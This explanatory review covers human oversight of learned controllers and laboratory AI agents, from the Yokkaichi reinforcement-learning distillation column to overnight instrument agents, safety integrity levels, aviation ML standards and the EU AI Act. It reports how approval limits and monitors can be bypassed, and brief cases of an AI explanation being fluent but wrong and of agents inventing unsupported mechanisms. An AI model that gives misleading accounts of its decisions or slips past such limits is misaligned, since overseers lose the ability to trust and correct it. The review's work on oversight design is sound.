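| Setting goals and limits beforehand | The next run | A tokamak controller with a 20-millisecond cycle |

*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) describes how a grid dispatcher works with an AI system. When part of the network is likely to become congested, the system recommends a remedy, along with its predicted effect and a confidence level. The dispatcher can accept it, ask for more information or look for a different remedy. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, a tool that offers operators several plans for the next 24 hours and leaves the choice to them.

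Plasma in a tokamak changes too quickly for a person to intervene. PACMAN, a framework that checks and limits learned controllers on the DIII-D tokamak, completes about 100 cycles in two seconds. A focused operator takes seconds to react, according to Andy Rothstein, who co-led the work, as reported by SciTechDaily. Even PACMAN's 200-millisecond warning of a tearing instability is too short for a person to use. Physicists therefore set the targets and limits before each discharge, study the data afterwards and adjust the controllers for the next one. This suits experiments with short discharges, but a fusion power plant that ran for weeks would need a safe way to change the targets while the plasma was burning.

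### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

At ENEOS Materials' synthetic rubber plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, a distillation column separates butadiene, one of the raw materials, from other hydrocarbons with similar boiling points. The liquid level in the column has to stay steady to protect product quality, and the column should use as much waste heat as possible to reduce steam use. The plant's conventional controllers could not balance these aims when the weather changed, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

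A reinforcement learning policy now sets both valves. The published figures come from ENEOS Materials, from Yokogawa, which supplied the system, and from coverage that Yokogawa sponsored, including Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. They are therefore not independent evidence. The project began in August 2020 and gave the policy control in stages:

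1. The team built a simulator from the plant's design information and operating data, and trained the policy in it.
2. Engineers reviewed the policy's decisions. If they found its behaviour hard to explain or its energy benefit unclear, they sent it back for more training.
3. For six months, operators reviewed the recommended valve settings and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's control system.
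4. The policy then set the valves directly, within rule-based limits. The existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could stop the policy at any time.

Besides reviewing average performance, the engineers asked questions such as what the policy would have done during past problems and whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions (Yokogawa, 2022). The companies also planned how to respond if the AI system malfunctioned.

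From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the policy ran for 840 hours without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. That record is still consistent with about 30 takeovers a year, as calculated earlier. The absence of takeovers also depended on how operators responded when they were worried. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during those 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. They evidently left it running, and the outcome was good. But the lack of takeovers alone can't establish whether operators had no doubts or had doubts and held back.

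The policy kept working as outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C over the year, and the company formally adopted it in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the policy used about 40% less steam than operators did when they held the level by hand. By September 2026 it had been in use for more than four years, and ENEOS reported no problems related to the model.

The 40% steam saving is relative to earlier manual operation, whereas the cooling trials alternated two controllers day by day. Changes in weather, feedstock or production could therefore explain some of the saving, though one that large is unlikely to come from these alone. Yokogawa's accounts also differ on whether the model that set the 840-hour record is the one in long-term use. According to the 2023 announcement, the same model stayed in use after a maintenance shutdown, but according to the later interview, a new, more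 stable version started in April 2022, after the shutdown.

### Shadow mode and entering settings by hand

In *shadow mode*, a policy receives live data and computes its decisions, but the software only records them while the existing controller runs the plant. *LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for data-centre cooling as the third of four phases. Engineers would first train the policy in a simulator based on the Frontier supercomputer in Tennessee, then test it on a small physical cooling system. After the shadow phase, the policy would control a non-critical part of the data centre under supervision. This is still a plan, and the results in *LC-Opt* come from simulation.

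In shadow mode, the policy only makes suggestions while the old controller runs the plant. The policy can't harm the plant this way, but it is also never tested on the conditions its own decisions would create. Suppose a policy for a water tank always suggests opening the valve slightly too far. Each suggestion looks reasonable in shadow mode because the old controller keeps the water level near its target. In real use, the small errors could add up until the tank overflowed.

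The hand-entry stage at Yokkaichi could expose such a problem because operators applied the settings they accepted to the valves. It also took far more work, with about 17,500 decisions over six months at one every 15 minutes around the clock. Because operators could reject recommendations, the stage tested the policy and the operators together. The share of recommendations they rejected, and their reasons, would show how much the policy still depended on them, but the companies' accounts do not include this information.

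### Faster decisions, less awareness

In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when operators receive advice from a learned policy. The 47 participants ran a simulated formaldehyde plant, and all of them had on-screen procedures for dealing with alarms. About half also had an AI system that diagnosed the fault, sometimes before the alarm, and suggested what to do. When a controller needed an exact setting, a reinforcement learning policy supplied it. As a precaution, the screen showed the setting only if it fell within a range calculated by a separate model based on expert knowledge.

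Each participant worked through three faults, lasting 15–18 minutes each. Those with the AI reacted sooner, recovered faster, followed the prescribed actions more accurately and reported a lower workload. But the plant ended up in much the same condition in both groups, and participants with the AI scored lower on questionnaires about their awareness of the situation, which contradicts the abstract's claim that awareness increased. The group without the AI also had a higher rating for overall performance, but that rating is hard to interpret because the paper defines it in two different ways.

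Other advice systems have done better. Abbas and colleagues cite an experiment in which 32 graduate students used a tool that identified the right procedure for faults in a nuclear plant. They made 25% fewer errors and took 25% less time to decide. Advice can therefore improve decisions, but faster decisions and a lighter workload are poor evidence that it has done so.

*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites several studies that found people cannot sustain close attention for hours, which is a problem for operators who only watch a system. Reliable automation can make this worse. Operators tend to underestimate the chance that a system will fail if it does so only once in 10 million hours, or about once in 1,100 years of continuous running.

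Making automation less reliable does not solve the problem of people missing its failures. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people noticed more failures when the automation failed more often, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* tested whether reliable automation makes people's minds wander more. The researchers expected that it would, but found no link. With only 16 participants, all volunteers from a French aerospace laboratory, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

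### Losing the skill to take over

The clearest figures on skill loss come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of it. The study followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who examined patients' bowels for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. After the centres introduced an AI system that points out suspicious growths, the doctors still did some examinations without it. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unassisted examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

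The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. But patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so a change in the patient mix or a seasonal effect could have contributed. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which describes a Norwegian trial, still calls the evidence scarce.

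The same question matters at Yokkaichi because manual skill is part of the plant's fallback. If operators stop the policy, they return to the normal control system, which could not control those two valves automatically. Someone then has to adjust them by hand, perhaps during the disturbance that made the policy fail. After more than four years of automatic control, newer operators may have had little practice. Staff report learning new ways to run the column by watching the policy, but watching an unusual valve movement is different from choosing one under pressure. Regular simulator practice or short periods of manual control would help maintain the skill and show whether it had faded.

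### Whether explanations help

An explanation might help an operator judge whether an unexpected valve movement is a good decision or a fault. Bezold and colleagues used three methods to explain the decisions of their compressor policy, described earlier. They fed it invented situations, measured how strongly small changes in each input altered its output, and estimated how much each input contributed to a decision. The policy relied mainly on system pressure and demand forecasts, which makes physical sense. These methods help engineers find a policy that has learned something absurd, but the results don't show that an operator with the same information would make better decisions.

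Naug and colleagues had a language model explain a cooling policy's actions in plain words and asked experts to judge the explanations. One gave a correct reason for raising the coolant temperature but did not explain how the policy had divided the coolant between three groups of servers. In another example, the policy had sent 61% of the coolant to the second group, which was producing the most heat. The explanation was fluent but wrong on the main point, because it said this group was cool enough for the controller to send coolant elsewhere. An expert praised it as one of the better examples and did not mention the error in the comment.

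Evidence about how explanations affect operators is indirect. In the formaldehyde experiment, participants who found the AI easier to understand also had better awareness of the situation, but this may be because more alert people understood it better. *Understanding Is Key* observed railway signallers at work and found that those who understood their automation better intervened less. They may have had good reason to trust it, or they may have become complacent. To find out whether explanations improve decisions, researchers would have to give explanations to some operators and not others, include some bad recommendations, and count how many of the bad ones each group accepts.

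### Laboratories that run overnight

In some laboratories, a language-model agent plans measurements, operates an instrument and interprets the results. Scientists usually cannot approve every step, because the agent is meant to keep working while they are away.

In *PACE-SIMS*, Ievlev, Hare and colleagues (2026) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used an agent to run an instrument that erodes a surface with an ion beam and identifies what comes off. Each measurement destroys the spot it examines, so a mistake cannot be undone. The researcher reviewed the plan once for its scientific sense and once, as an executable program, for its safety limits. After each measurement, the agent could accept the result, correct a setting by a fixed rule and measure again elsewhere, repeat the measurement once, or stop and call a person. A separate program enforced the limits and kept a single record of all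 decisions.

The run took 8.1 hours and produced 35 measurements of four thin films. The approved plan assumed that one setting would suit all four, as a human operator typically would. The films needed settings that differed by 44%, and three of them would have missed the quality target with the original setting. The check after each measurement caught the problem, though Ievlev and colleagues acknowledge that simple rules would have made the same corrections. The agent was more useful when the ion source faltered. It repeated the measurement, found the signal about 30% too low, and stopped to call an operator, who realigned the source. People attended the run for 40 minutes, and nobody was needed at the instrument for the last 6.7 hours.

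Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, describe an agent in Toronto that analysed 28 small reactions to find which oxidant produced the most of a dye. The researcher approved the goal, method, permitted samples and number of injections into the instrument once, at the start, and separately switched on the agent's permission to act. During the longest period without a message from the researcher, nearly eight and a half hours, the agent submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results. It flagged two samples as probable failed transfers and one as a poor measurement. Chemists reviewed the agent's interpretations and agreed with them. The team also made the dye separately to confirm its identity.

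The software logged 465 tool calls by the agent and refused or deferred 12 requests. One request tried to use the instrument before the researcher had given permission, and the others were duplicates or conflicted with another use of the instrument. But about 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher raised its limit from 20 injections to 30 by editing the record directly, because the interface did not allow changes to an approved plan. The campaign used 20 injections, so the original limit would have been enough. Another 12 injections took place outside the campaign and did not count towards its limit. The team never tested the emergency stop in operation.

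A limit can change what an agent does even if the agent never reaches it. When Liu and colleagues replayed the stored data with a budget of 28 injections, enough for every sample, the agent worked through the plate in order and reached the best sample at its 21st injection. With tighter budgets, it typically reached that sample by about the seventh. The team ran the large budget only once, so this may not be a general pattern.

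### What needs approval, and what the checks miss

Other systems limit their agents in different ways. In *Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments* (2026), the agent runs on a separate computer and has no direct access to the instruments. A program checks that each request is within range, obeys the hardware safety rules and does not clash with another job. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (2025) describes an agent at the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in California. The agent uses a framework called Osprey, which writes a complete plan before acting. According to *Osprey* (2025), operators can approve, edit or reject each step, but can also turn this review off with a short command.

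| System | What needs a person's approval | What can go ahead without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ion-beam instrument | The plan, the program and its safety limits | Measurements, rule-based corrections, one repeat |
| Dye analysis | The goal, method, permitted samples and number of injections | The order of samples, repeats and interpretation |
| Quantum sensing | Changes to the control code | Measurements that pass the automatic checks |
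| Particle accelerator | Each step, if operators turn review on | Everything within the normal hardware limits, if they do not |

*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends that a person confirm any consequential or irreversible instrument action and any change to stored data. The log it proposes records who made the request, which tool the agent used, the tool's settings, the result, and any operator override. New tools and skills, like memories that an agent has stored, could change the agent's behaviour without anyone noticing, so the paper also recommends reviewing new tools and skills before release.

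These controls mostly concern what an agent does to the equipment and are much less useful for checking its conclusions. Ding and colleagues point out that an agent can follow the right procedure, obtain a real measurement and still invent a mechanism to explain it. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) tested agents on simulated versions of real laboratories, built mostly from real data, and the best model averaged less than 50 points out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5's most common experimental error was accepting a mechanism without a test that could rule out the alternatives. A scientist who checks only the instrument log would miss this error.

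### Is the supervision only nominal?

One objection to these arrangements is that people approve what they cannot properly judge. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites evidence that experienced software developers trust a coding agent's plan to match what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) cites earlier research in which human oversight of algorithms often became a matter of procedure. More requests for approval could make this worse, since someone who has accepted many good recommendations has little reason to study the next one closely.

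The usual reply, which is partly right, is that people do not need to judge every action if they control the goals, the limits and the decision to move a system to the next stage. At DIII-D, this kind of control is the only way to supervise events that last milliseconds. At Yokkaichi, the engineers could send the policy back for more training, and the operators had six months to refuse its settings. In the ion-beam experiment, the people who approved the plan missed a false assumption, but a quality limit they had also approved exposed it.

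However, the reply holds only if the limits are hard to get around and cover the important risks. The researcher in Toronto changed a limit in minutes and skipped the approval step. The change did no harm, but a limit that someone can rewrite in the record offers little protection when people are in a hurry. A limit on injections or valve positions also doesn't help with a danger nobody thought of, or with a wrong conclusion drawn from good data.

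Authority also moves to different people. The operators at Yokkaichi could stop the policy, but some phoned to ask first. An operator who has to justify stopping the policy, but not letting it run, may wait too long. A plant can reduce this risk by telling operators in advance that they may stop the system without permission and that nobody will blame them for a false alarm.

Engineers can also test the supervision itself. They can plant bad recommendations in a simulator exercise and count how many the operators accept, record how often reviewers reject a plan and whether those rejections were justified, and try the emergency stop during a real run. A low rejection rate may mean that the plans are good or that the reviewers have stopped reading them, and the planted recommendations help distinguish between these explanations. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM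 Collaboration* also describes prompts that deliberately slow people down and encourage them to think critically about the AI's output. Such a prompt could ask an operator to choose a valve setting before seeing the recommendation, which would be practical to do every 15 minutes and would keep the operator in practice.

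## What standards and laws require

For many machines, the engineers and operators of a learned controller have to convince a regulator or an independent assessor that it is safe. Safety engineers developed the established way of doing this for systems that people design from written requirements.

### How engineers justify a safety system

The work starts with a *hazard analysis*, a systematic search for ways the system could cause harm. Engineers estimate how often each kind of harm would occur and how serious it would be, then compare this risk with the level society will tolerate. If the risk is too high, they add a *safety function*, such as a switch that closes a tank's inlet valve when the water gets too high.

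IEC 61508, the basic international standard for electronic safety systems, has four *safety integrity levels* (SILs). For a safety function that has to act no more than once a year, the level limits the probability of failure each time. For one that acts more often or continuously, it limits the rate of dangerous failures:

| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
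| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

Suppose a tank's ordinary controller lets the water reach the switch once every ten years, and the owner will tolerate one overflow in 2,000 years. The highest acceptable chance that the switch fails is then

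$$\frac{\text{tolerable overflows per year}}{\text{times the switch has to act per year}} = \frac{1/2000}{1/10} = \frac{1}{200}$$

The switch therefore has to meet SIL 2. If a learned controller lets the water reach the switch once a year, the acceptable chance of the switch failing falls to 1 in 2,000, which is SIL 3. A learned controller can raise the SIL that a safety function must meet even when the controller is not part of that function.

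The level also determines how strictly engineers must work. They link every requirement to a part of the design and to a test (*traceability*), check each stage against the one before (*verification*), and check that the finished system does its job (*validation*). An independent assessor then reviews the evidence, and at SIL 4 the assessor should come from a separate organisation. Many industries collect the evidence in a *safety case*. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), this approach depends on defining the operating conditions in advance and then running the system under similar conditions.

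Testing alone is rarely enough to show that a controller meets a SIL limit. By the $3/T$ rule, showing that it meets even the loosest limit, fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, takes about 300,000 hours (34 years) of testing without a dangerous failure. The standards therefore rely heavily on evidence about how people designed the system, and much of that evidence does not exist for a learned policy.

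### Where a learned policy fits badly

In conventional safety software, an engineer can justify each part of the code by pointing to a requirement. The requirements for a learned policy are partly implicit in its reward, simulator and training data, where an omission is easy to miss. For example, one reward used at EXL-50U left out the plasma's shape. If the shape had been a written requirement, engineers would have had to test it.

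*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE on a draft aviation standard, points out that people cannot directly understand the design of a complex model or trace its details back to the aircraft's requirements. A report on the website of ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, also discusses this loss of traceability.

Engineers cannot close this gap by inspecting the network. No engineer could identify which parameters in the TCV tokamak's control policy keep the plasma away from the wall, and the strongest formal proofs about control so far cover much smaller networks.

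Retraining a policy can change every parameter at once, so the new policy may lose a behaviour that earlier tests confirmed. The engineer then has to repeat the tests or show that the old and new policies behave alike wherever it matters. After changing one line of a conventional program, by contrast, an engineer can often work out which tests to repeat.

The National Academies committee lists similar difficulties for machine learning in general. A model's outputs are always approximate, and they cannot be trusted on inputs unlike the training data, which existing methods have trouble recognising. The committee's main finding is that machine learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, and must reconcile them if machine learning is to fulfil its potential for performance and safety. It also criticises machine learning researchers for appearing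 ready to enter safety-critical fields without carefully examining all the risks.

The National Academies compare a 5% error rate, which is excellent on a well-known image test, with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ that standards call for in critical subsystems. They consider this gap essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone. The comparison is rough, because a mistake about one image does not necessarily make the whole system fail. A car's camera takes many pictures of the same pedestrian, and the car may also have radar. But a model that misses a pedestrian in one picture will often miss the same person in the next, so extra pictures help less than they would if the errors were independent.

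### Standards for functional safety and AI

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers AI used inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, and AI used to design safety functions. The Yokkaichi chemical plant is an example of the second case, since its existing alarms and interlocks stayed active while the learned policy ran. The document is a technical report, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements.

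A series of technical specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is due to build on the report. BSI, the British standards body, says the series covers all types of AI unless otherwise stated, with specific details on machine learning. That would include reinforcement learning, though the series may not address it in detail. The part containing worked examples was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 11 April 2026.

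ECSS's *Machine Learning Handbook* (2024), written for European space projects, focuses on supervised and unsupervised learning and places the learned model inside a "safety cage". NASA recommends that projects keep AI out of safety-critical uses unless the appropriate authority has approved a documented safety case and risk controls.

### What an applicant has to show in aviation

US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules require an aircraft system to perform its intended function without introducing an unacceptable hazard. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* applies these rules to AI and holds the designer responsible for meeting them. But the usual methods assume that the designer can explain every aspect of the design. The FAA's page on its machine learning work, *Technical Discipline*, acknowledges that traditional design assurance is not enough for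 machine learning systems.

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write standards for the industry, are drafting a method to fill this gap, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US. Under the August 2025 draft, an applicant would take roughly these steps:

1. Assess what would happen if the function failed. The answer sets an assurance level from E (no effect on safety) to A (a possible catastrophe).
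2. Confirm that the level is no higher than C, since the method does not apply above that.
3. Write requirements for the whole system that guide the model's performance, the quality of its data and the development process.
4. Define the boundary of the learned part, including the data processing it needs.
5. Train the model offline by supervised learning and show that it meets its performance thresholds.
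6. Install the fixed model as software or hardware and show that the result qualifies.

Level C covers failures that would significantly reduce safety margins or add to the crew's workload, but would not normally kill anyone. A wrong command from the emergency-descent policy that Raz and colleagues tested in simulation could destroy the aircraft, so that policy would fail at step 2. A policy that only suggested fuel-saving speeds might pass step 2, but it would fail at step 5 because it was trained with reinforcement learning.

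An engineer could use supervised learning to train a second network to imitate that policy. This might satisfy the wording of step 5, but the second network would copy any faulty behavior the first had learned from a flawed reward. For now, designers who want to use reinforcement learning have to develop their own assurance method and coordinate it with the FAA.

In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE planned to publish the first issue of the standard in June 2026 and to cover reinforcement learning in the second issue. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now gives a target of 31 December 2026 for the first issue. A separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due by 30 June 2027.

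The first issue also excludes models that keep learning in service. The FAA calls these *learning* AI and calls models that stay fixed in use *learned* AI. A policy that engineers train in a simulator by any method and then freeze is learned AI. The cooling controller that retrained every day is closer to learning AI. The FAA warns that learning AI may adapt in ways that weaken its original safety profile, according to *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* in Military & Aerospace Electronics.

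European guidance has gone further on reinforcement learning, but only in draft. In 2025, EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. They cover supervised and unsupervised learning, and AI that assists people or works with them (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). EASA (2026) then released a draft concept paper that adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the responsible person may be remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August 2026. The paper is non-binding technical guidance.

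A US research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), also recommends new standards and certification processes made for AI. The project behind it ended in September 2024, so its assessment may not reflect the latest drafts.

### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

Most duties in the EU's AI Act concern *high-risk* systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice faults, guard against trusting it too readily, override its output and stop it safely. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

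Oversight has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so a person does not have to approve each action of a controller that acts every few milliseconds. A safe stop may be harder to provide, because some machines have no simple safe state.

A controller in a machine or in critical infrastructure can be high-risk only if it is a *safety component* or, in some cases, a regulated product in its own right. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, clarified the term. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. One that only optimises performance does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The table applies these rules to some simple cases:

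| Learned controller | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Saves energy in a town's heating network, where a failure would only raise costs | Not high-risk |
| Detects dangerous pressure in a water supply and closes a valve | High-risk, with duties from 2 December 2027 |
| Stops an industrial robot when a person comes too close | High-risk if the law requires an outside assessment, with duties under machinery law by 2 August 2028 |
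| Controls a plasma and exists only for scientific research | Exempt |

The definition does not say whether to take the plant's other protection into account when judging if a failure is dangerous. If an optimising controller could overfill a tank of hot liquid but an independent switch would stop the filling, the controller's owner could argue that its failure endangers nobody, and a regulator could reply that the switch is there because the failure is dangerous.

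For infrastructure, the Act covers safety components used to run critical digital infrastructure and road traffic or to supply water, gas, heating or electricity. Chemical plants are not on this list, so a European version of the Yokkaichi controller would most likely be high-risk only if it were a safety component of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment.

The duties for infrastructure were due to apply from 2 August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. The European Union attributes the delay to late standards and to national authorities that were not ready.

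The AI Act's main requirements no longer apply directly to machines. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. In principle, this spares manufacturers a second assessment under the AI Act, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*.

A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin must comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It is unclear whether retraining would count as a significant change. For systems that keep learning in use, the Act allows changes without a new assessment if the provider planned and documented them in the original one. The draft aviation standard excludes systems that keep learning in use.

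The EU AI Act exempts AI that people develop and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A policy that a European university builds for its own experimental tokamak would normally qualify, but a version sold to power companies would not. The Act also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions, such as a trial on a town's water supply. An exempt experiment still has to comply with other safety laws.

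### Whether to keep learning out of the safety function

The reasons for keeping a learned controller outside the safety function are mainly practical. Engineers can build a simple switch to a known safety integrity level (SIL), and retraining the controller does not invalidate the evidence for the switch. They can therefore improve the controller often without seeking new approval for the safety function. This works only if the switch has its own sensor and the controller does not trigger the switch more often than the switch's designers assumed.

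However, some safety functions need abilities that conventional programs lack. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, gives examples that include perceiving the surroundings in poor visibility, which conventional engineering cannot readily do. Excluding machine learning from such a task may leave a pilot with no automatic protection. The learned models that predict tearing on DIII-D are another example, since they can give the control system time to try to prevent it.

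Aviation already has one example of learning in a safety function. The FAA notes that ACAS X, the newer family of collision-avoidance systems, replaced rules written for particular scenarios with risk models developed through machine learning. Its designers used dynamic programming to calculate tables of decisions in advance, so regulators could examine fixed tables. It is therefore a good precedent for optimisation in a safety function, but a weaker one for a large neural network.

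One compromise is to let a learned component add protection but never remove any. In the tank, a learned monitor could close the valve early but could not stop the conventional switch from closing it. If the monitor halved how often the water reached the switch, overflows would fall from one in 2,000 years to one in 4,000. But the owner could not count this benefit in the safety case without strong evidence, and so has less reason to install the monitor.

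The compromise also depends on false alarms being harmless. Closing a tank's valve unnecessarily reduces production slightly, but an unnecessary avoidance manoeuvre can put an aircraft in the path of another. There is little reason to put a learned policy in charge of a tank's final shutdown. When an aircraft is landing in fog, however, the alternative may be a pilot who cannot see the runway, so a fair assessment would compare the learned system with the risk that the pilot already faces.
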